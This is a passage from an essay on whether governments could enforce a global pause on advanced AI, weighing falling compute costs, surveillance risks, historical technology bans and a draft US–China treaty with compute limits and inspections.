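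Barnett and colleagues put AI in this category, and they reject the hope that countries might settle for AI that only assists human workers. They expect full automation to outcompete such AI in the long run, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

Drago replies that people can sometimes create a substitute on purpose. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported them through years of losses. He also cites the moon landings and AI itself, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He hopes that talented engineers will make a similar effort to build AI that keeps people employable. But his examples all involve speeding up a technology. They show that people have some choice over the order of inventions, but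 they don't show that governments could hold back a technology their rivals want.

Drago also mentions that Meta reportedly had to offer one AI researcher about $1.5 billion. If so few people can advance the field, a government has fewer people to regulate. It also has more to lose if any of them emigrate, as William Cockerill did.

Another possible reply is that humanity's ability to coordinate can change, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat past failures to coordinate as evidence that coordination will almost always fail. The emperor who banned the ribbon loom could not keep Basel's ribbons out of Frankfurt, a city in his own empire. Modern governments have customs records, satellites and instant communication, and AI might help them negotiate agreements and detect cheating. However, AI may also improve faster than governments do.

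### Tax havens and falling costs

Two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried that a pause might last too long. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI, meaning systems that could cheaply do almost all human intellectual work, for more than ten extra years with no fixed date for letting it resume. He thought even a short pause could become a long one, because nobody knew how to prove such a system safe. His position makes sense only if governments might sustain a pause for a decade or two but could not sustain it indefinitely without much more power.

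Barnett compares AI to tax havens to explain why restraint would need a world police power. Governments as a group want to tax capital, but any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the others, and havens have survived repeated attempts to get rid of them. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Barnett suggests it could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

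The comparison assumes that the country breaking the ban would benefit. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that a dictator who expected to lose control to a superintelligent machine would be no more eager to build one than a biological weapon. Barnett answered that governments might not agree about the danger, that they already accept known risks by burning fossil fuels, and that one defector is enough to defeat a ban. The two rulers in the economists' example could maintain a shared ban only if neither expected to gain much by breaking it alone.

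Barnett's other reason is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he suggests that about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level system. That much computation cost around a million dollars in 2023. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban raised the price of chips by 1,000 percent, progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. Algorithms have improved even faster. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved every nine months. Stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing what researchers try and what they publish.

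The economist Robin Hanson gives a higher figure in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026). He writes that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for the last four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. The table shows how the cost of a capability that costs 1 billion dollars today would fall if each of these trends continued.

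| Trend | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price halves every 2.5 years | $570 million | $250 million | $63 million |
| Algorithms also halve the cost every 9 months | $90 million | $2.5 million | $6,000 |
| Total cost falls tenfold every year | $10 million | $10,000 | 10 cents |

The ten-cent figure is not a realistic estimate, and Hanson's figure is for using AI rather than training it. But the table shows that the difficulty of enforcing a ban depends heavily on whether costs would keep falling during it. If only hardware improved, after ten years the job would still take a large organization that inspectors might notice. If algorithms also improved at their old pace, inspectors would have to watch individuals.

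Barnett expects algorithms to keep improving, because small experiments and shared papers drive much of the progress. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts expects the improvement to slow dramatically as money and talent move to other industries. A reader of Barnett's essay similarly argues that a tenfold price increase for chips would remove much of the profit that pays for better ones. Heninger is probably right that progress would slow, since the recent fall in costs came while companies were investing heavily. But a slower fall in costs would still weaken the ban over a longer period.

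### Power over every country

Nora Belrose, whom AI Impacts quotes, fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe". To show what such enforcement might look like, Barnett borrows a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when a computer detects something suspicious. Barnett thinks supporters of a pause would end up with this if they insisted on keeping the pause going, though he does not accuse them of wanting it. He also worries that the effects would outlast the ban, and cites East Germans, who remained more likely to vote for socialists long after the Berlin Wall fell.

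Hanson has a similar fear, that ordinary bureaucratic growth could leave an AI regulator controlling most computing. A treaty might at first cover only a few American and Chinese companies and the specialized chips they use. As costs fell, more countries and more kinds of computer would be able to produce powerful AI, so the regulator would have to expand just to enforce the same limit. There is also no clear line between AI and other software, and regulatory agencies tend to grow even when the technology doesn't change.

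Some proposals would regulate only the most powerful AI systems at any given time and relax the rules for older ones. Hanson thinks even that would "in effect require a world government", since many countries would soon have to obey the regulator. Existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge.

One reader told Barnett that he was worrying about the wrong outcome, because people and governments would abandon a pause before accepting total surveillance. That seems likely, at least in democracies. This makes tyranny less of a danger, but a pause would still fail once it became hard to enforce.

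Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, and Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify a damaging remedy. Neither thinks the case for expecting such a catastrophe is strong enough. Their disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is, which the history of looms and printing presses can't settle.

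### When there is no outside

People who credit Europe's progress to its political fragmentation have a particular reason to fear a body that could stop AI everywhere. Galileo's manuscript could reach a printer in Leiden, but a worldwide ban would be designed to leave no place where the banned work could continue. If a foolish or corrupt authority held the same power, its victims would have nowhere to go.

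Such a body would also find it harder to notice its own mistakes. If every country had obeyed the ban on the ribbon loom, Frederick II of Prussia would have had no cheap foreign ribbons to change his mind. Honest officials enforcing a worldwide ban on AI would have the same difficulty, because no country would be using AI and showing them its benefits or dangers.

Hanson has remarked that authorities have blocked big changes that were later "unblocked due to outside forces", but that no committee in history has held a change back until it looked safe and then allowed it. Japan's ban on large ships fits the first part of his remark well. The gig mill law and the Ming sea ban do not, since both ended mainly under pressure at home. But neither government was waiting for proof that what it had banned was safe, so neither case contradicts his claim about committees.

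The danger of a world authority over AI depends on what else it could do. Rivalry among European states protected inventors and heretics of every kind, but an agreement limited to AI would still leave countries competing over medicine, energy, weapons and everything else. Inspectors who count chips in large data centres would have little power over a dissident with a laptop, far less than an agency that could search every laptop.

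A world authority might also enforce a ban badly. The Ming court's own magistrates helped the smugglers, and a global regulator would likewise have to rely on local officials, some of whose governments would want the technology. It could be oppressive and still miss many violations.

### Bans without a police state

Heninger thinks this discussion is too dramatic. For decades after 1978, the United States started almost no new nuclear power plants because a regulator had made them too expensive. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have guessed that the cause would be a war or an Orwellian dictatorship. He thinks AI could go the same way, with one field stagnating while the rest of society carries on.

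Heninger gives other examples. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), although no law explicitly forbids it. Regulation has almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A country that ignores everyone else's restrictions does not necessarily end up with better technology. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of the usual rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines worked less well, which Heninger attributes to the West's lead in medical research.

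Governments can also act against people in other countries without a world police power. The United States tried the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried even though he had moved his business to the Bahamas, and it got Swiss police to arrest football officials. Heninger thinks governments could likewise pursue AI researchers based on where they live as well as where their computers are. But this works only when the other government cooperates, and one that was sheltering an AI project because it wanted the results would presumably refuse.

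These examples show that restraint does not always require a police state. They are less helpful for judging whether AI is an ordinary case, because nobody expected a faster vaccine trial to change the balance of power. Heninger argued in 2023 that governments did not expect AI to change it either, because they had heard grand promises about other technologies and had no particular reason to believe the ones about AI. That argument looks weaker now. In a June 2026 paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

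The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) argues that a pact between the two would make everyone feel more secure, but expects the attempt to regulate AI to fail. One of Barnett's readers listed ten governments that could compete in AI and gave each a 20 percent chance of agreeing to pause, which makes the chance that all ten agree about one in ten million. Another reader pointed out that the decisions would not be independent, since all ten governments would see the same facts about AI, so the chance could be far higher.

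### Fifty years or a thousand

Barnett's warning about a police state applies to a pause of more than a few decades. Replying to a reader, he accepted that a taboo might hold AI back for many decades without a world government. He thought this unlikely because well-funded companies were already trying to build advanced AI, the chips it needed also ran video games, and a single success could spread by copying. Some people had asked for much longer pauses. Barnett said the philosopher William MacAskill had suggested that humanity might spend a million years reflecting before building advanced AI.

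Most supporters of a pause want a far shorter one, so the threat of a police state is much less relevant to them. They still have to explain how a ban would survive thirty years of rivalry and falling costs, but a ban of that length would not be unusual historically.

Heninger doubts that a police state would help sustain a thousand-year pause. He thinks that an institution lasts only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and that the Soviet Union fell because its elite had stopped believing in it. On this view, a weaker institution that people believed in could outlast a stronger one that they only feared. No modern regulator is old enough to test this, but Hume thought something similar about China, where the emperor did not need to enforce deference to Confucius. Barnett fears that if a ban lasted for centuries because people had come to see technological stasis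 as natural, they would have little reason to lift it even after someone had worked out how to build AI safely.

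## Whether technologies still move when one country restricts them

The ribbon loom moved from Haarlem to Basel with the help of one smuggler and a friendly city council. Modern research cannot move so easily if Heninger of AI Impacts is right that innovation clusters rarely re-form abroad after regulation destroys them. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that such clusters are hard to build because they need educated people, capital, the rule of law, the prospect of profit and a culture that encourages new ideas. Few countries have all of these, and countries that flout international rules typically do not attract innovators.

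One of Heninger's examples is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Its staff invented the transistor, the Unix operating system and much else between 1945 and 1980. Its research community fragmented after an antitrust case broke up the parent company, and Heninger thinks the world may have missed some inventions as a result. That is plausible but impossible to check. Computing kept advancing because Silicon Valley was already thriving. Losing a cluster probably matters much more when there isn't a second one.

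### Nuclear power

Heninger's strongest example is nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to produce 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have produced about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Regulation was one reason, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders even before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

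American restrictions did not stop other countries from building and using nuclear reactors. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years, starting from a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. China connected its first reactor to the grid in 1991 and has since built more than fifty. A newer Westinghouse design, the AP1000, began producing power in China in 2018, five years before the first American one did, in Georgia.

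Heninger's claim is about inventing better reactors. He points out that countries building new nuclear plants still use types that engineers developed before 1970. Even China's two seemingly new types are based on older reactors. Its experimental molten salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows an American experiment that produced 7 megawatts between 1965 and 1969. Its pebble-bed reactor, which began producing power in 2021, is based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988.

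The pebble-bed reactor is better evidence than Heninger allows that a technology can move abroad when one country restricts it. Germany gave up on the design, and China took it over and built a plant with about fourteen times the electrical output of the German one. But the move was slow, and the Chinese plant started 33 years after the German one closed.

It is also hard to know how much of the stagnation in reactor design came from American rules. French and Soviet engineers had clusters of their own, which the US regulator did not control, and they mostly stayed with the old types too. Utilities may simply prefer a reactor that their operators and suppliers already understand. (Airliners still have roughly the layout they had in the 1960s, and nobody banned new ones.)

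### Encryption

During the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The version they could usually sell abroad had a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by using a network of computers to try possible values.

Federal investigators investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written an email encryption program called PGP, for three years but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let it unlock encrypted phone calls, and gave up on it within a few years. Most of the export controls on encryption lasted until January 2000. Barnett and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what happened when they write that the government prosecuted developers and that its efforts collapsed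 within five years.

By the late 1990s, American export controls were keeping little encryption technology from people abroad. Phil Zimmermann's publisher had printed the source code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book, which was legal to export, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000, the American government chose a design by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

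This weakens a general version of the cluster claim, since foreigners were advancing the technology as well as copying it. Cryptography needs mathematicians and ordinary computers, and many countries had both. But the controls had a lasting effect on security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites would still accept the weak keys from the era of export controls, which attackers could exploit.

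### Stem cells

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Research on newer lines remained legal if someone other than the federal government paid for it. Roger Pedersen, a well-known scientist, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, and many expected others to follow.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected without the federal funding restrictions. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities, and Americans who worked with partners abroad, led the recovery. California voters helped in 2004 by approving 3 billion dollars for stem cell research, so scientists who wanted to avoid the federal rules could often find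 another funder instead of moving abroad.

A partial substitute for embryonic stem cells also appeared in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like them. The next year his group and an American one did the same with human cells. President Obama removed the 2001 funding limit in 2009. A funding limit is much weaker than a ban, so this case shows only that a leading cluster can survive eight years of mild restriction.

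### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. China had the largest share of the world's mining power until its government banned mining in June 2021. By January 2022 the United States had the largest share, at 37.84 percent, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The table shows how China's share changed.

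| Date | China's reported share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July 2021 | 0% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |

Much of the decline in China's share of Bitcoin mining came before the ban. Cambridge Judge Business School found that the share fell by almost thirty percentage points in the nineteen months to April 2021, more than the net fall from then to January 2022.

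The July figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. The data come from mining pools, which record where each miner's internet connection appears to be. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners seem to have hidden behind foreign proxies until they thought it was safe to stop. Many had probably never left China. If so, some of the mining that other countries seemed to gain that summer was still happening in China, and China's true share in January may have been higher than 21 percent.

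Even so, the ban probably closed or drove out a large part of the industry in one of the world's most closely policed countries. It had much less effect on Bitcoin itself, whose total computing power dropped by about half and recovered within months. The supply of new coins also stays roughly constant, so when half of the miners switch off, the rest earn about twice as many coins each. In the two-ruler model, a shared ban failed when the reward for being the only one to break it was large enough, and in Bitcoin that reward grows automatically as others comply.

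### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Economists used Italy's ChatGPT block to measure what people lose when they cannot use an AI tool, and they got conflicting answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers and finds no significant change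 in overall output. Less experienced Italians became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), finds that productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block.

These studies measure output in different ways, and both of Kreitmeir and Raschky's papers rely on data from a few days just before Easter. GitHub Copilot, another AI tool for programmers, remained available. The results are weak evidence of how harmful it would be to lose today's much more capable systems.

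The evidence of evasion is more consistent. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale, and they were about 21 points higher on average over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found about 9 percent more use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations. Searches don't show that people used VPNs, which many employers forbid, but interest had faded by the end of the week, as one would expect if people had found a way in.

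Determined users could get around Italy's block, but it was still useful to the regulator because OpenAI made changes so that it could operate legally in the country.

### Data centres in the United States

A much larger test began in 2026, when American towns and counties started refusing the data centres that train and run AI. Local governments passed 173 moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). By October, nearly 500 communities had paused or banned data centres (KGTV, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). Voters then supported tighter controls in 46 of 47 local measures (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). The communities' complaints are mostly about electricity, water, noise and pollution, so few of them are trying to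 restrain AI itself.

So far, local moratoria on data centers have stopped very little construction. In a project-by-project review, the research firm SemiAnalysis found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with a moratorium. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts of this capacity, will probably be delayed. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. Most of the moratoria did not cover the relevant site or permit, or were not in force at the relevant time, so the developers did not need to move.

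When a town opposed a data centre, the developer sometimes found land the town did not control. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. The federal government approved one on public land nearby in June, and the company withdrew its request to the city (Sheehan, *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land*, 2026). The move to federal land may still fail. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reports that an appeals board found that federal regulators had probably broken environmental law.

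Other developers may not need to find a place without a ban. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certain data centres from local rules, and federal officials are considering at least 35 applications related to data centres on public land in six western states. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, argues that projects are going to places that cannot refuse them or badly need the money. The examples are consistent with this argument, but they do not show how many projects moved because of a ban. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, finds that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural areas, where land is cheaper anyway.

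Larger governments are harder to avoid. In November, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American county, paused approvals for twelve months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Texas paused approvals in August, and its next governor has promised a moratorium. Before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) called a long freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. They wrote that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the twenty leading states was already under construction, but most of the 62.2 gigawatts they expected in 2028 was not.

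Kump cites an estimate that the Texas moratorium could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts. That is more than the whole country is expected to add in 2028, so the estimate probably includes many projects that are years away or will never be built.

These moratoria are more like the guild restrictions that pushed work from one English or French town to another than like a national ban. A developer who loses one site can look for another in the same country, with the same currency, courts and customers. Nobody yet knows how many developers would go abroad if a moratorium covered the whole United States.

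### What made an activity easy to move

The table compares the cases with the two main things a government might restrict in AI, which are training a frontier model (a system more capable than any before it) and running a model that somebody has already trained.

| Activity | How mobile it was | How soon it paid | Substitutes | Was using it easier to move than advancing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
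| Nuclear power | Low | After a decade or more | Coal and gas | Yes |
| Encryption | Very high | At once | Few | Only slightly |
| Bitcoin mining | High | Within days | None for machines that can only mine | Yes, since miners could buy their machines |
| Stem cell research | Moderate | After many years | Reprogrammed cells, from 2006 | Unclear, with few treatments to use |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Very high | At once | Other AI tools | Yes |
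| Data centres | High before construction, low after | Within a few years | Few, apart from using less computing | Yes, since operators buy the chips |
| *Training frontier models* | Moderate | Within months of finishing | Older models, except for a country seeking a lead | Not applicable, since training is the advance |
| *Running existing models* | High | At once | Many other models | Yes |

Encryption and Bitcoin mining quickly moved or went underground when governments restricted them. Both were easy to move and made money almost immediately, while nuclear power had neither advantage. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell which of these features mattered more. Substitutes also seem to help a restriction by giving people less reason to evade it, as coal did in the United States for nuclear power.

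AI training is harder to move to another country than Bitcoin mining but easier to move than nuclear power. A Bitcoin miner can put machines in any warehouse with cheap electricity. A frontier training run needs a very large number of advanced chips, which come from few suppliers, working together in one or more large data centres. Moving all that would take a year or more and would be hard to hide. But the researchers can work from almost anywhere, and a company can start selling a new model soon after finishing it, while a reactor's owner waits decades to recover the cost. A restriction on training would therefore face more pressure than restrictions on nuclear power did.

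The cluster claim is also weaker for AI than for an industry with only one centre. Chinese companies already train advanced models, so they would not have to rebuild the American cluster if the United States restricted it. They would lose American research to learn from, which might slow them down, but they could continue.

Running a model is much more like encryption, because once a developer has published a model, or a thief has stolen it, anyone with enough chips can run a copy. A single user needs far fewer chips than training required. A country that blocks a foreign service can expect what Italy saw. It would have more control over mass use, because serving millions of people takes data centres that inspectors can find. People also don't learn how to train a better model by having a copy of an existing one, so restricting training could slow progress even if existing models spread everywhere.

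## Whether agreement among a few governments could be enough

Almost any town in seventeenth-century Europe could have found a carpenter to build a ribbon loom, so the emperor needed the help of hundreds of local governments to stop the looms. Very few countries can train a frontier AI model, so some supporters of AI restraint think a treaty among those countries and their chip suppliers would be enough, without a world government.

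### Who would have to agree

American companies train the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. In 2025 Scher and colleagues, who have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too and the two countries did nothing to stop anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Two governments could therefore delay progress for a while by themselves, but they would need help to make the delay longer.

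Much of that help could come from the few places that make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips require. ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Two or three companies, led by two in South Korea, make most of the fast memory the chips also need.

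A treaty would need the United States and China, which train the AI models, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply the parts. It might also need Japan, which makes some of the specialized materials and equipment. By comparison, Europe had 114 states in 1300. Taiwan would be an awkward member because China claims it, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

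China is becoming less dependent on these suppliers. Within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese firm SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, according to international relations researcher Muhammad Amir in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. A Chinese supply chain would make it harder for the treaty's other members to enforce it by cutting off China's supplies, though it would not increase the number of governments that must agree, since the treaty needs China anyway.

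A treaty will also need more parties if training keeps getting cheaper. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued while the leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Scher and colleagues use a slightly faster rate, a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 top-end chips today would need only 16 after about eight years. Long before then, more and more countries would be able to afford powerful AI, as Hanson warned, and a treaty with six parties would no longer be enough.

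Newcomers also do not have to start from nothing, because many developers have published the weights of their models (the numbers that training produces), and anyone with the right chips can download and modify them. Beijing is using open-source AI to court other countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A treaty could not take these models back, although it might stop people from improving them on a large scale.

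Like Heninger, Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, in his case because researchers need many chips to test their ideas. A treaty among only a few governments could stay effective for longer if it began soon and restricted research as well as chips.

### Whether each side would keep its word

Limiting an agreement to a few governments helps little if each would gain by cheating. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development plausibly has this structure but does not claim to prove it. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more hopeful.

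In his example, two countries can rush to build superintelligence. If yours builds it and the other does not, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent, and otherwise you shape the world order. If your rival builds it first, the risk is 60 percent, and otherwise your rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent, and the resulting order is somewhere between yours and your rival's.

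Let extinction be worth 0 to you, your own preferred order 1 and the shared order v. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9v. You should hold back too if

0.9v > 0.5, or v > 5/9 (about 0.56)

If its rival is rushing, a government does better to rush too, because getting there first lowers the risk and gives it an order it prefers. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both governments hold back, or both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

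The table adds two assumptions to Carlsmith's numbers. Each country has an even chance of finishing first if both rush, and the shared order is worth the average of the two countries' preferred orders.

| Outcome | Value to you if your rival's order is worth 0.2 | Value to you if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.29 | 0.25 |
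| Only your rival rushes | 0.08 | 0 |

The extinction risks are the same in the middle and right-hand columns, but the middle column is a stag hunt and the right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma because each country dislikes the other's idea of a good world more. With these assumptions, restraint is stable only if each country values the world its rival would create at more than a ninth of the value of its own. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction would break the agreement even if it fully accepted the extinction risk.

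A stag hunt also requires each side to be fairly confident that the other will hold back. With the values in the middle column, holding back makes sense only if you think your rival is at least 84 percent likely to do the same. If there were several rivals, each independently 97 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them would do so would be above 84 percent with five rivals but not with six. The required confidence falls if the two sides dislike each other less, and would be only 23 percent if your rival's order were worth 0.8 to you.

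This analysis assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. A government that thought rushing carried only a 5 percent risk would value rushing alone at 0.95, more than it would value nearly any shared order. Carlsmith recognizes that such a government might rush whatever its rival did and not want a treaty. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

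### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty would create an executive council with the United States and China as its only initial members, and it could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. Other countries would join the treaty, and some might later join the council.

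Under the draft agreement, a few governments with the power to enforce a ban would apply it to the whole world, including themselves. Scher and colleagues say that a halt has to reach every country, and they expect the two powers to bring in the rest through persuasion, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

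| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the ban's limit would be below the amount of computation companies were already using when Scher and colleagues wrote. They chose a low limit to allow for better algorithms.

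To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into facilities that inspectors could visit. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller, hidden group could not easily train a banned model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 of these chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

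Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to see whether the owner had described it honestly. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would let people run existing models but, with current methods, not train large new ones. New chips would stay under observation from the factory to the data centre.

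Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Officials could keep a list of that many people, but ideas are easier to hide than data centers. Carlsmith worries that it would take frightening surveillance to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research.

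Countries that stayed out would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. They might still rent computing power in a member state, where inspectors could see how they used it. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt the project. Countries that depend on imported chips would therefore have a strong incentive to join. But these measures would do little to restrain China if it left with its own chip industry intact.

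Resuming development would raise another problem. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors, but Carlsmith doubts that the United States and China would trust any international body to do the same. If Chinese inspectors had to judge whether an American model was safe, the US government would assume that the model's methods would soon reach Chinese laboratories. The draft already has a version of this problem, since inspectors would see training code and data, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead.

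Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI systems for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He doubts that it could do so for decades, because of algorithmic research. He would count even a short pause as a success, because he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research. But he also fears that enforcing a pause would concentrate power.

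### What earlier agreements achieved

| Agreement | Coverage | Cheating | What members gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five naval powers | Some ships over the weight limit | Many battleships, but not their navies |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None, because the Soviet Union refused | Not applicable | The bomb, for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 191 parties, with four nuclear states outside | Several secret programmes | The bomb, except for five states that kept it |
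| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Nearly every state | A huge Soviet programme | A weapon of doubtful military value |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every member of the United Nations | Smuggling and illegal production | Chemicals with affordable substitutes |
| Human cloning | Many national bans but no global treaty | No confirmed case | Very little |

The Baruch Plan shows that having few parties does not guarantee agreement. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was its only serious rival. The American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international body take control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, after which the United States would give up its weapons. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history,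 reports several explanations for the plan's failure, including Cold War tension, secrecy and the Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. China might suspect the same of any AI treaty that froze the American lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the strongest states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their bombs, and the other members promised not to get any. Hatz reports one explanation, that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, so four more is a good result by comparison. But an AI treaty on this pattern would let the United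 States and China keep racing while they held everyone else back.

Inspectors have also missed violations. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how Iran secretly worked on nuclear weapons until an opposition group exposed the work in 2002. International inspectors then went in, confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. (This is Peter Barnett, who also helped write the draft AI treaty, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.)

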